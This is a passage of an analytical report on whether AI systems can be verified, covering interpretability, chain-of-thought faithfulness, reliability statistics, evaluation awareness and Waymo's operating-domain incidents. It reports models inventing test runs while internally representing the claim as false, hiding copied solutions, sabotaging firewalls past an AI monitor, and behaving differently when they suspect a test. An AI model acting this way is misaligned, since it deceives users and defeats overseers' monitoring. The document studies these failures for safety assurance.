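- It breaks a rule, represents this internally as wrong, and describes the action as routine.
- It reports a result while representing that result as made up.

Anthropic concluded that earlier models had behaved in similar ways and that none of these behaviours indicated a significant misalignment problem. A reader could find the list more alarming than Anthropic did. The exercise could not measure how common the behaviours were, because the investigator looked at transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The activations also came from an early version of the model, so the findings may not apply to the released version.

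*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 card as reporting that 43 per cent of the transcripts in the card's main behavioural test scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to something the model chose to do. cheema objects that the card doesn't report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a tester knows that many of her observations may be unrepresentative, but she doesn't know in which direction and can't correct her results.

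Interpretability findings are one part of the evidence that bears on releasing a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives four reasons for thinking that the company's models have no severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training it used, and its alignment assessment, which includes interpretability. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published when the model was released in September, describes an audit of the model's behaviour as the most comprehensive alignment test Anthropic runs.

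Anthropic therefore uses interpretability as a check on evidence that comes mainly from behaviour. Outsiders can't tell exactly how the company combines the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that close decisions about Anthropic's risk thresholds still come down to "vibes". He still thinks most of the decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low.

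### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

People could oversee language models much more easily if they could trust the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into questions and checking whether the models mentioned using them. Counting only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore usually not have known what had changed the answer.

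This experiment shows that written reasoning can leave out a cause, and Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which it gave a false one. Haiku was given a math problem with a suggested answer. Its written steps appeared to lead to that answer, and someone who checked only the last step would have found nothing wrong. But the diagram of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, choosing an intermediate value that would produce the suggested answer.

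The investigation of Mythos 5.1 found similar cases in a far more capable model. In one, a user asked for a better computer opponent in a browser game. The model could not run code in that conversation, but it wrote two versions and reported that the second had won decisively in its "runs". According to the autoencoder's description of the activations at that point, the model "never actually ran it" and was inventing the experiment. In other transcripts, the model argued at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readings suggested that it had already decided.

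A reviewer could have caught the false report without looking inside the model, because she could see that the model had no way to run the code. The internal reading suggests that the model represented the claim as false while making it, which is closer to lying than to confusion. The reviewer should reject the report in either case, but the developer would need to fix the two faults differently.

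A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the cause of its bad behaviour. In a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to write things it had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax. It wrote in its reasoning that the claim was untrue and that it would follow the instruction because the harm seemed low.

A model's final report to a user can be less complete than its reasoning. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks in which the solution was already somewhere in the files. The model used the solution without mentioning its source 70.1 per cent of the time. An engineer who read that the model had fixed a fault would not learn that it had copied the fix.

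Other tests measure what happens when a model has a reason to leave things out of its written reasoning. In one set of software tasks, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task, such as weakening a firewall, without arousing the suspicion of an AI monitor that could read everything it wrote. The model succeeded unnoticed in about 13 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning switched on, and in about 22 per cent with it switched off. Longer reasoning may therefore give a monitor more to notice, but it doesn't guarantee detection. The model succeeded most often when it was told that a reviewer would read every word and was forbidden to mention the side task.

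In these tests Anthropic told the model to be deceptive and searched for instructions that would make it succeed. The percentages therefore measure what the model can do under conditions that favour an attacker, not how often it does such things unprompted. They still matter to anyone whose process model relies on the written reasoning, because they show that the model can do harmful work while writing very little about it.

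### Error rates and time

For the developer, the evidence is fairly good. Persona vectors can separate datasets that will spread a known bad trait from those that won't, and researchers have measured the method's error on small models. She has weeks to act on the result. She would need to repeat the measurements on her own model, and the method doesn't protect her against traits she hasn't thought of.

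The tester has weaker evidence. She can sometimes find an objective that someone has planted, and she can sometimes see that a model internally represents a situation as a test. But she can't yet put a figure on the chance that a serious problem has escaped her. Suppose she runs an audit that finds hidden objectives in 70 per cent of the models that have one and never raises a false alarm. If she thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of a hidden objective, a clean result should lower this to

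(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3 per cent

That is worth having, but it is hardly enough for a system that could kill people. The 70 per cent would also have to be measured on objectives as well hidden as the one she is worried about. Success with planted objectives may not carry over to one that arose by accident.

The engineer who reviews the coding agent has the least time. In 2025 it took Anthropic a few hours to understand the diagram for a short prompt. If her agent runs 10,000 commands a day and each takes three hours to explain, the company would need 3,750 people working eight-hour days. At the success rate reported for Haiku, about a quarter, they would get a satisfying account of about 2,500 commands. Even this estimate is too generous, since each diagram explains only one word or fragment of the output.

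She would have to use automatic readings instead. A hypothetical tool might flag 90 per cent of invented test reports and 5 per cent of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 reports were invented, it would flag 90 of those and 495 honest ones. Only about 15 per cent of its warnings would be correct, but she could easily check each one by running the tests again. That would leave 10 invented reports undetected instead of 100. To rely on a real tool, she would need to know its rates for ordinary work, which can't be measured using transcripts chosen because they already looked suspicious.

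Anthropic's investigator reads transcripts after the model has acted. That is early enough to correct an invented test report, but too late to stop an irreversible command, such as one that deletes the only copy of a customer's records. A probe could check each command before it ran, but it would have to distinguish deletions the user had approved from those the model only represented as approved. In the cases Anthropic found, the second kind also looked like permission in the model's internal representations.

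## What tests and operating records can prove

An engineer who can't explain a network can still run it many times and count its failures. The case for bounding a network's behaviour depends on these counts, because even the designer of a guard needs to know how often the network and the guard fail together. How much the counts can prove depends on how rare the failure has to be.

### The rule of three

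Suppose a network fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how high p could still be. By convention, she rules out any p that would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value she can't rule out satisfies

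(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails at most once in 100 uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A network that fails exactly once in 100 uses would pass all 300 trials one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed |
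|---|---|
| One in a million uses | 3 million uses |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013 | 275 million miles |

The second figure is three times the 115,000 years that Bloomfield and Rushby mention for aircraft. A machine that fails once in 115,000 years on average has a 37 per cent chance of running that long without failing, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence.

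The figure for cars comes from the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). They calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

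Engineers reached similar conclusions about ordinary software long before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for one such computer to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 running at once. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that engineers can rarely demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

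Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the same standard in about 16 months. The coding agent is somewhat similar. It may run 10,000 commands a day for one company, so 3 million clean commands would take 300 days, but a developer can run thousands of copies at once and finish much sooner. Someone still has to decide whether each command was right, which would take one person about 25 working years at a minute per command.

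A larger fleet would also cover the required miles sooner. In a discussion among safety engineers in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" and asks why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months, and Waymo's taxis have already driven more than 200 million. So a record can be long enough to compare a network with human drivers on deaths. But the cars drive most of those miles with the public on board, after somebody has decided to release them. And Jones's fleet would still need 120 years to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

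### What the engineer believed beforehand

The rule of three treats the tester as if she knew nothing about the network before she started. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask instead how much a clean record should change an engineer's mind. For an engineer who starts in complete ignorance, the chance that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

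t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. To be 95 per cent sure of another year, the engineer would need 19 years without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a further million is only about one in 1,000.

An engineer who has good reasons to trust a system before testing it can end up much more confident than the tests alone would justify, but mostly because of those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if she tests the system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, she must have practically believed this before the test.

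Aircraft makers do have such reasons, because they understand their designs. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that accidents of modern aircraft have come from wrong requirements, and none from a failure to check the systems against their safety requirements, although the checks are mostly code reviews, automated analysis and tests. For components that learn from data, they say that engineers have to use methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and that these give "very low confidence". They add that trying harder with everyday methods isn't enough for a critical system.

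Could a developer's success with earlier networks take the place of that understanding? Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models as one reason to think its current ones have no serious hidden misalignment. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

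(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight sound models in a row, the formula gives a one in ten chance that the ninth is unsound. The real chance is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A developer whose new model is much more capable than the last has an obvious reason to doubt that the two are alike.

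What observation can prove depends on what the engineer already knows. She can establish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from about 3,000 tests without knowing anything about the network. To establish the lower rates that aircraft need, she must have a process model good enough for her to judge failure improbable before testing.

### Uses that nobody tested

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, such as "the agent passed 10,000 test tasks", from the useful claim that engineers want to draw from it, such as "the agent won't delete our customers' records". Some theory has to connect the two. In the rule of three, the theory is that real use resembles the tests and that the system stays the same. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is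 plainly too strong.

The damage from the first assumption is easy to calculate. Let q be the fraction of real use that lies outside what was tested. The rule of three limits the failure rate for the rest of the use, but the tests give no information about this fraction, so in the worst case the network fails every time. The overall bound is then about

(1 − q)(3/n) + q

With 3 million clean trials and q = 0, the bound is one in a million. If one use in 1,000 lies outside the tests, so that q = 0.001, it becomes

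0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

or one in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. With infinitely many clean trials, the bound would still be one in 1,000.

The worst case may be too pessimistic. If the tester had reason to think that the network fails in only 1 in 100 of the untested uses, those uses would add one failure in 100,000 uses overall instead of one in 1,000. That is still ten times the rate she hoped to show, and her reason would have to come from knowledge of the network, because no test covers these uses. She could also try to show that q is tiny by sampling real uses and checking that her tests covered each one. But the rule of three applies to this check too, so to show that q is less than one in a million, she would have to sample 3 million real uses and find none outside her tests.

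She also has to decide when a test covers a use. Engineers who test bridges can rely on continuity, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers can't rely on continuity in software. It fails on particular combinations of events, so a program can work on two inputs and fail on one that seems to lie between them.

Networks can also fail after a change that looks minor to a person. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a network-controlled drone that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drone. Someone who had seen only its results on the first track would have had no warning of this.

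*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote the questions in families of four, each with an original and close variants. On single tries, the best five of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. When a family counted only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86 per cent. When one success was enough, the five models scored 100 per cent, so they could answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

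Part of the drop is arithmetic, since anyone who is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. One correct answer therefore doesn't show that the network can handle that sort of case. The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters more for a car than for a coding agent.

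*EarthRecord* (2026) reports a similar result without any variants. Researchers ran each model three times on 226 questions about changes in land use. Claude Opus 5.5 got 193 questions right every time, 20 wrong every time, and 13 right in some runs but wrong in others. The six leading models each had between 11 and 28 such mixed results. A single run would have recorded each of these questions as simply right or wrong.

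A tester who runs 1,000 questions 3,000 times each gets 3 million answers but samples only 1,000 situations. If every answer is right, she can say the network is very reliable in those situations. But her upper bound on the share of other situations in which it fails is 3/1,000, the same as if she had run each question once.

### Networks that recognise tests

If a driving network's tests contained no snow, testers can add some, but it is much harder for them to reproduce the condition of not being tested. That condition can matter when a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

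Suppose an agent can tell that a fraction s of its real tasks are not tests, and does no harm on any task that might be one. Then s replaces q in the formula. If s is 0.1, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour is at least one in ten, however many tests the agent has passed. As models get better at telling tests from real work, s approaches 1, and a clean test record alone puts no limit on how often they do harm in use.

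Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in nearly every case, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The share of cases was less than half by the stricter measure in Anthropic's system card. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

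Suspicion breaks the assumption only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment suggesting that it sometimes does. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. A tester who had only the second figure would underestimate the cheating by a factor of nearly five. The work took a couple of days and covered one task of this kind, and the post calls it "all very tentative".

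Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a difference in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what a test was measuring. For example, an agent might mistake a blocked file for a test of persistence and bypass a restriction that it would have respected in ordinary work.

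Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that a task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the test's objective changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may explain part of the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark. If so, a tester needs to know what the model identifies as the test's objective, as well as whether it detects the test.

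The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Given both results, a tester can't assume even which way her tests err. She will be overconfident in a network that behaves better under test than in use, and she may reject a safe one that behaves worse under test.

Testers can reduce the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use by drawing their evidence from real work. OpenAI has started to track this gap directly, which could help testers correct their results for decisions that agents face every day. The correction would be much less reliable for a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks, since a comparison of ordinary size would contain few examples or none. Testers can also steer the model's activations to suppress its recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then rely on interpretability to correct the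 behavioural evidence, so they can no longer treat the network as a black box.

### Networks that change

The second assumption is that the system in use is the one that was tested. This can be false even for ordinary software, because programmers fix the faults that testers find, and the record from before a fix belongs to a slightly different program. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. For critical software, the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

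Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

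An engineer can often show that a change to a conventional program affects only one part, but she usually can't show this for a neural network, because further training can alter its behaviour on tasks unlike the new examples. Training on insecure code, for example, has led models to give misaligned advice. In principle, the count of trials without a failure therefore restarts at zero with each new version.

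Jones's imaginary fleet of 100,000 cars covers about 52 million miles a month. If the maker replaces the network every month and nobody dies, the rule of three gives each version an upper bound of about 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the rate for human drivers. That bound does not improve however many years the fleet runs.

That is too strict if each version closely resembles the last, because the old record still provides some evidence, though it is hard to say how much. Strigini reports that later research has tried to account for changes in a car or its use, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

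Fable 5.2 is a documented case of an update that changed the relation between tests and use. In the same experiment, its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without the extra sentence and 53 per cent with it. A tester could reasonably have concluded from these results that telling a Claude model about the benchmark makes little difference, but this was wrong for Fable 5.2. Four days before the post, its author had published a general finding of this kind, that models often go on cheating when they are obviously in a test.

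The update reduced cheating overall, but it also made the test result a worse guide to what the model does when nobody mentions a benchmark. A controller who keeps her old process model after such an update will misread the new feedback.

*EarthRecord* contains a plainer case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was wrong in all three runs on 16 of the 226 questions, and the later GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in all three on 31. The older version had therefore answered at least 15 questions correctly at least once that the newer one never did. The newer version had mixed results on 11 questions instead of 20, so it was more consistent but, on these questions, also more often consistently wrong. A company that had tested GPT-6 Sol on this work and then switched to GPT-6.1 Sol because of its higher version number could have lost accuracy without noticing. Three runs are few, and some of the difference may be chance.

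The deployer can refuse updates and keep the version she has tested. This preserves her record but leaves known faults in place, and it doesn't stop the network's surroundings from changing. Alternatively, she could release each update to a few users first. Bloomfield and Rushby list the distribution of updates among the risks that developers of AI services should assess, and cite the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers.

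### A test that stopped a release

Tests are much better at revealing a common fault than at proving that a rare one is absent. If a network misbehaves once in 100 uses, 300 realistic trials have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. A tester who finds such a fault can take the simple control action of refusing to release the network.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

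For this decision, the testers had to distinguish a version of the model fit for release from one that wasn't, and they had months rather than seconds to do so. Nobody had to know which computations made the model deceptive. This supports the view that controllers can manage with evidence about behaviour. The decision also answers the cynical objection that developers will always find a reason to ignore safety tests.

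The decision may still have been mistaken, because Hsu and Arnesen's results raise the possibility that an OpenAI model would behave better in real work than in tests. But a missed fault may harm users much more than a false alarm before release harms the developer, who loses time and money. Refusing to release a doubtful model can therefore be sensible even when the tests are imperfect.

A developer who rejects one version usually trains another, and the new version's test results then need more caution. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests by luck. If the developer trains five unsafe versions in turn and would release the first to pass, the chance that one of them gets through is

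1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

The chance is higher still if the developer uses the failed tests to guide the next round of training. Testers can limit this by holding back some tests and using them only once, on the version the developer intends to release.

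## Whether an operating domain can be specified and enforced

Test results don't usefully bound how a network will behave in conditions the tests didn't cover. A deployer can use an operating domain to try to keep the network out of those conditions. This works only if somebody can specify the conditions in which the network may run, and something keeps it within them.

### Setting a domain for a car

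For the driving network, the work has four steps:

1. **List the conditions.** Engineers state the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the car may drive.
2. **Cover them with tests.** They show that the car performs well enough throughout the list.
3. **Detect an exit.** Something in the car or the control room has to notice when conditions leave the list.
4. **Reach a safe state.** The car then stops or pulls over before the new conditions cause harm.

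The National Academies describe a promising way to do the listing and testing, which starts from a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain or a merge onto an expressway. For each scenario, the engineers decide how accurate the learned components must be and how much training data that will take. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so without a separate target for each scenario, good results in common situations can hide bad ones in rare situations.

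A catalogue of ten conditions with four settings each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Engineers can't test them all, so they have to assume that the network behaves much the same between tested points as it does at them, an assumption that often fails for software. The National Academies also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently. If their lists agree, that is some evidence that nothing important is missing, though people with the same training may overlook the same thing.

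Detecting an exit is easy for some conditions. A satellite receiver can show whether the car is on a permitted street. Fog is harder, because the detector may need a neural network to recognise it, and that network will make its own mistakes. Engineers must also choose how sensitive to make the detector. If 800 cars each check their surroundings once a minute, and one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the fleet makes about five needless stops an hour. A more sensitive setting that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would catch more real exits but cause 48 needless stops an hour.

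A simple calculation shows how the steps fit together. Let q be the share of trips that run into conditions outside the domain, m the share of these exits that the detector misses, and r the chance that the car responds badly to an exit it has detected. The share of trips that leave the domain without reaching a safe state is

q × (m + (1 − m) × r)

If q is one in 1,000 and both m and r are one in 100, the result is about one in 50,000. The detector and the safe stop cut the exposure to about a fiftieth without anyone having to learn how the network behaves outside the domain. However, the calculation depends on accurate values of m and r, and engineers measure those only on the exits they anticipated.

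### What aviation adds

Aviation regulators ask for a more exact description of the domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (second issue, 2024) distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system will operate from those for which engineers have designed the part containing the network. For that part, the applicant must identify the relevant parameters, the range of each and how its values are distributed. The applicant must then show that the training and test data are complete and representative by that description. While the system runs, it should monitor whether its inputs stay within the description and alert users when they don't.

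For a camera system that helps a pilot find the runway, the parameters might include distance, height, visibility and the angle of the sun. A low sun and a wet runway may each be within the permitted range, but the data may contain hardly any landings with both. A monitor that checks each range separately would accept such a landing, whereas one that also checks how the values are distributed could raise an alarm.

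The guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, so somebody is there to take over, whereas a driverless car has nobody at the controls to warn. Cities are also harder to describe than runway approaches, because runways have known positions and standard markings.

### New things inside the domain

A car can meet something unfamiliar without leaving its operating domain. The National Academies call a city street an open world, meaning that new kinds of vehicles, objects and situations will keep appearing there even when the weather and location are within the domain's limits. The car therefore needs to detect unfamiliar things as well as recognize when it has left its domain.

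Novelty detectors can miss new objects because of how networks learn. The detectors compare the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones, but a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Suppose every vehicle in the training images had wheels, so the network never had to represent whether a vehicle has them. It may then represent a hovering delivery machine much as it represents a van, and the detector will not flag it as new.

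Engineers can test a detector by leaving some kinds of object out of training and checking whether it flags them. The result applies to new kinds of object only if they resemble the ones left out, and nobody can check that before the car is on the road. The National Academies find that detectors that flag when a car leaves its operating domain are easier to evaluate but rest on a similar assumption. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical methods behind them discount rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

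They want a car to act on its uncertainty, for example by slowing down to get a better look at an object it can't identify from 100 metres away. They also want developers to collect the cases that surprise it, retrain the network on them and extend the system to handle them. This keeps the description of the domain up to date, but each retraining produces a new version with a shorter track record.

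### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best evidence for restricting the operating domain. Nobody has a full explanation of the networks that drive them, but the cars run in areas that the company has mapped and regulators have approved. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
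|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 357 | 82 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 841 | 82 per cent |

The figures in the first row imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Luck can't explain the difference, even though 3 is a small number. If the cars' true rate were 9 crashes over this distance, they would have had 3 or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time, and 9 would still be 84 per cent fewer than 58.

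Waymo's researchers calculated the human figures from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash that involved a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault. The comparison uses drivers in the same places, so the limited domain doesn't give the cars an unfair advantage.

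Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, and the researchers corrected for this only in the row for any reported injury. The other two rows may therefore understate how much better the cars did. The researchers also couldn't adjust for the time of day, which affects how often people crash. None of the cities gets much snow. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have had only about three fatal outcomes over this distance, so the record is too short to show much about deaths alone.

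Waymo's researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their latest paper there covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total, and Waymo calculated the newer figures itself by the same method. Outsiders can repeat the calculation because the crash reports come from a federal database and Waymo publishes its mileage.

The record is strong evidence that people can run a network that drives more safely than humans do without having a full model of it. It doesn't show how much of that safety comes from the operating domain, since the cars also have a checking layer and remote staff, and never drive drunk. The result also may not hold in a larger domain, and the domain keeps growing. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts had reservations about an earlier version of the data because it came only from urban roads mapped in advance. CBS News'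 *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) greatly enlarged the permitted area in November 2025.

### Floods, closed lanes and school buses

A mapped road can fall outside the operating domain when conditions on it change. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The detector had worked, so the fault was in the car's response. Waymo restricted its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles to change the software.

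In Phoenix the same month, the cars failed even to detect that they were leaving their operating domain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions on which they drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The closures were planned in advance, but the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then on 18 May seven more cars entered freeway lanes they should have avoided. The recall notice that followed, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

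Waymo paused its freeway service again and resumed it later in the year. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways starting on 11 November. It told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and fixes (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

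These episodes show both the strength and the weakness of an operating domain as a control action. The DMV could remove freeways from the domain within a week without needing to know why the network misjudged closed lanes, and the removal was bound to stop the incursions there. But Waymo and the DMV narrowed the domain only after cars had driven into places where people might have been working. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident. The same corrections would look much worse if the first failure had killed a construction worker.

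Narrowing the domain also does little to prevent a fault that occurs in everyday situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so a deployer could exclude them only by taking the cars off the road at certain hours. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after 17 November 2025.

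### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross a junction with dark traffic signals by treating it as one where every driver stops and takes a turn, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that its choice was the safest. With so many signals dark, these requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

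The city's transport agency later told the state regulator that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area and that they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these cases, but somebody had to retrieve it in the rest. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

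Each car was arguably inside its domain, since its designers had planned for dark signals, but the fleet as a whole was not. The remote staff could have coped on every ordinary day and still failed in a power cut. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. The staff then get 200 requests an hour, and ten workers can handle 600. If a power cut makes each car ask once an hour, the staff get 800 requests an hour and the backlog grows by 200 an hour. After three hours, a car that asks for help waits an hour for an answer.

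The people in charge had misjudged several things:

- **Demand for help.** Waymo's confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment. The company wrote afterwards that it was refining the procedure to match its current scale.
- **Safe stopping.** One stopped car is usually harmless, but hundreds can block ambulances, fire engines and each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that it may be hard to clear such a jam if remote staff treat each car as independent.
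- **When to withdraw.** Firefighters went to the substation at 2.18 p.m., but Waymo did not suspend its service until 5.55 p.m.
- **An earlier warning.** During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. If so, interpretability research would not have prevented it. The controllers' process model was wrong about the number of requests, the number of staff and the streets, and people could have worked out all three without looking inside a network. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, so outsiders can't check whether the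 staff could now cope.

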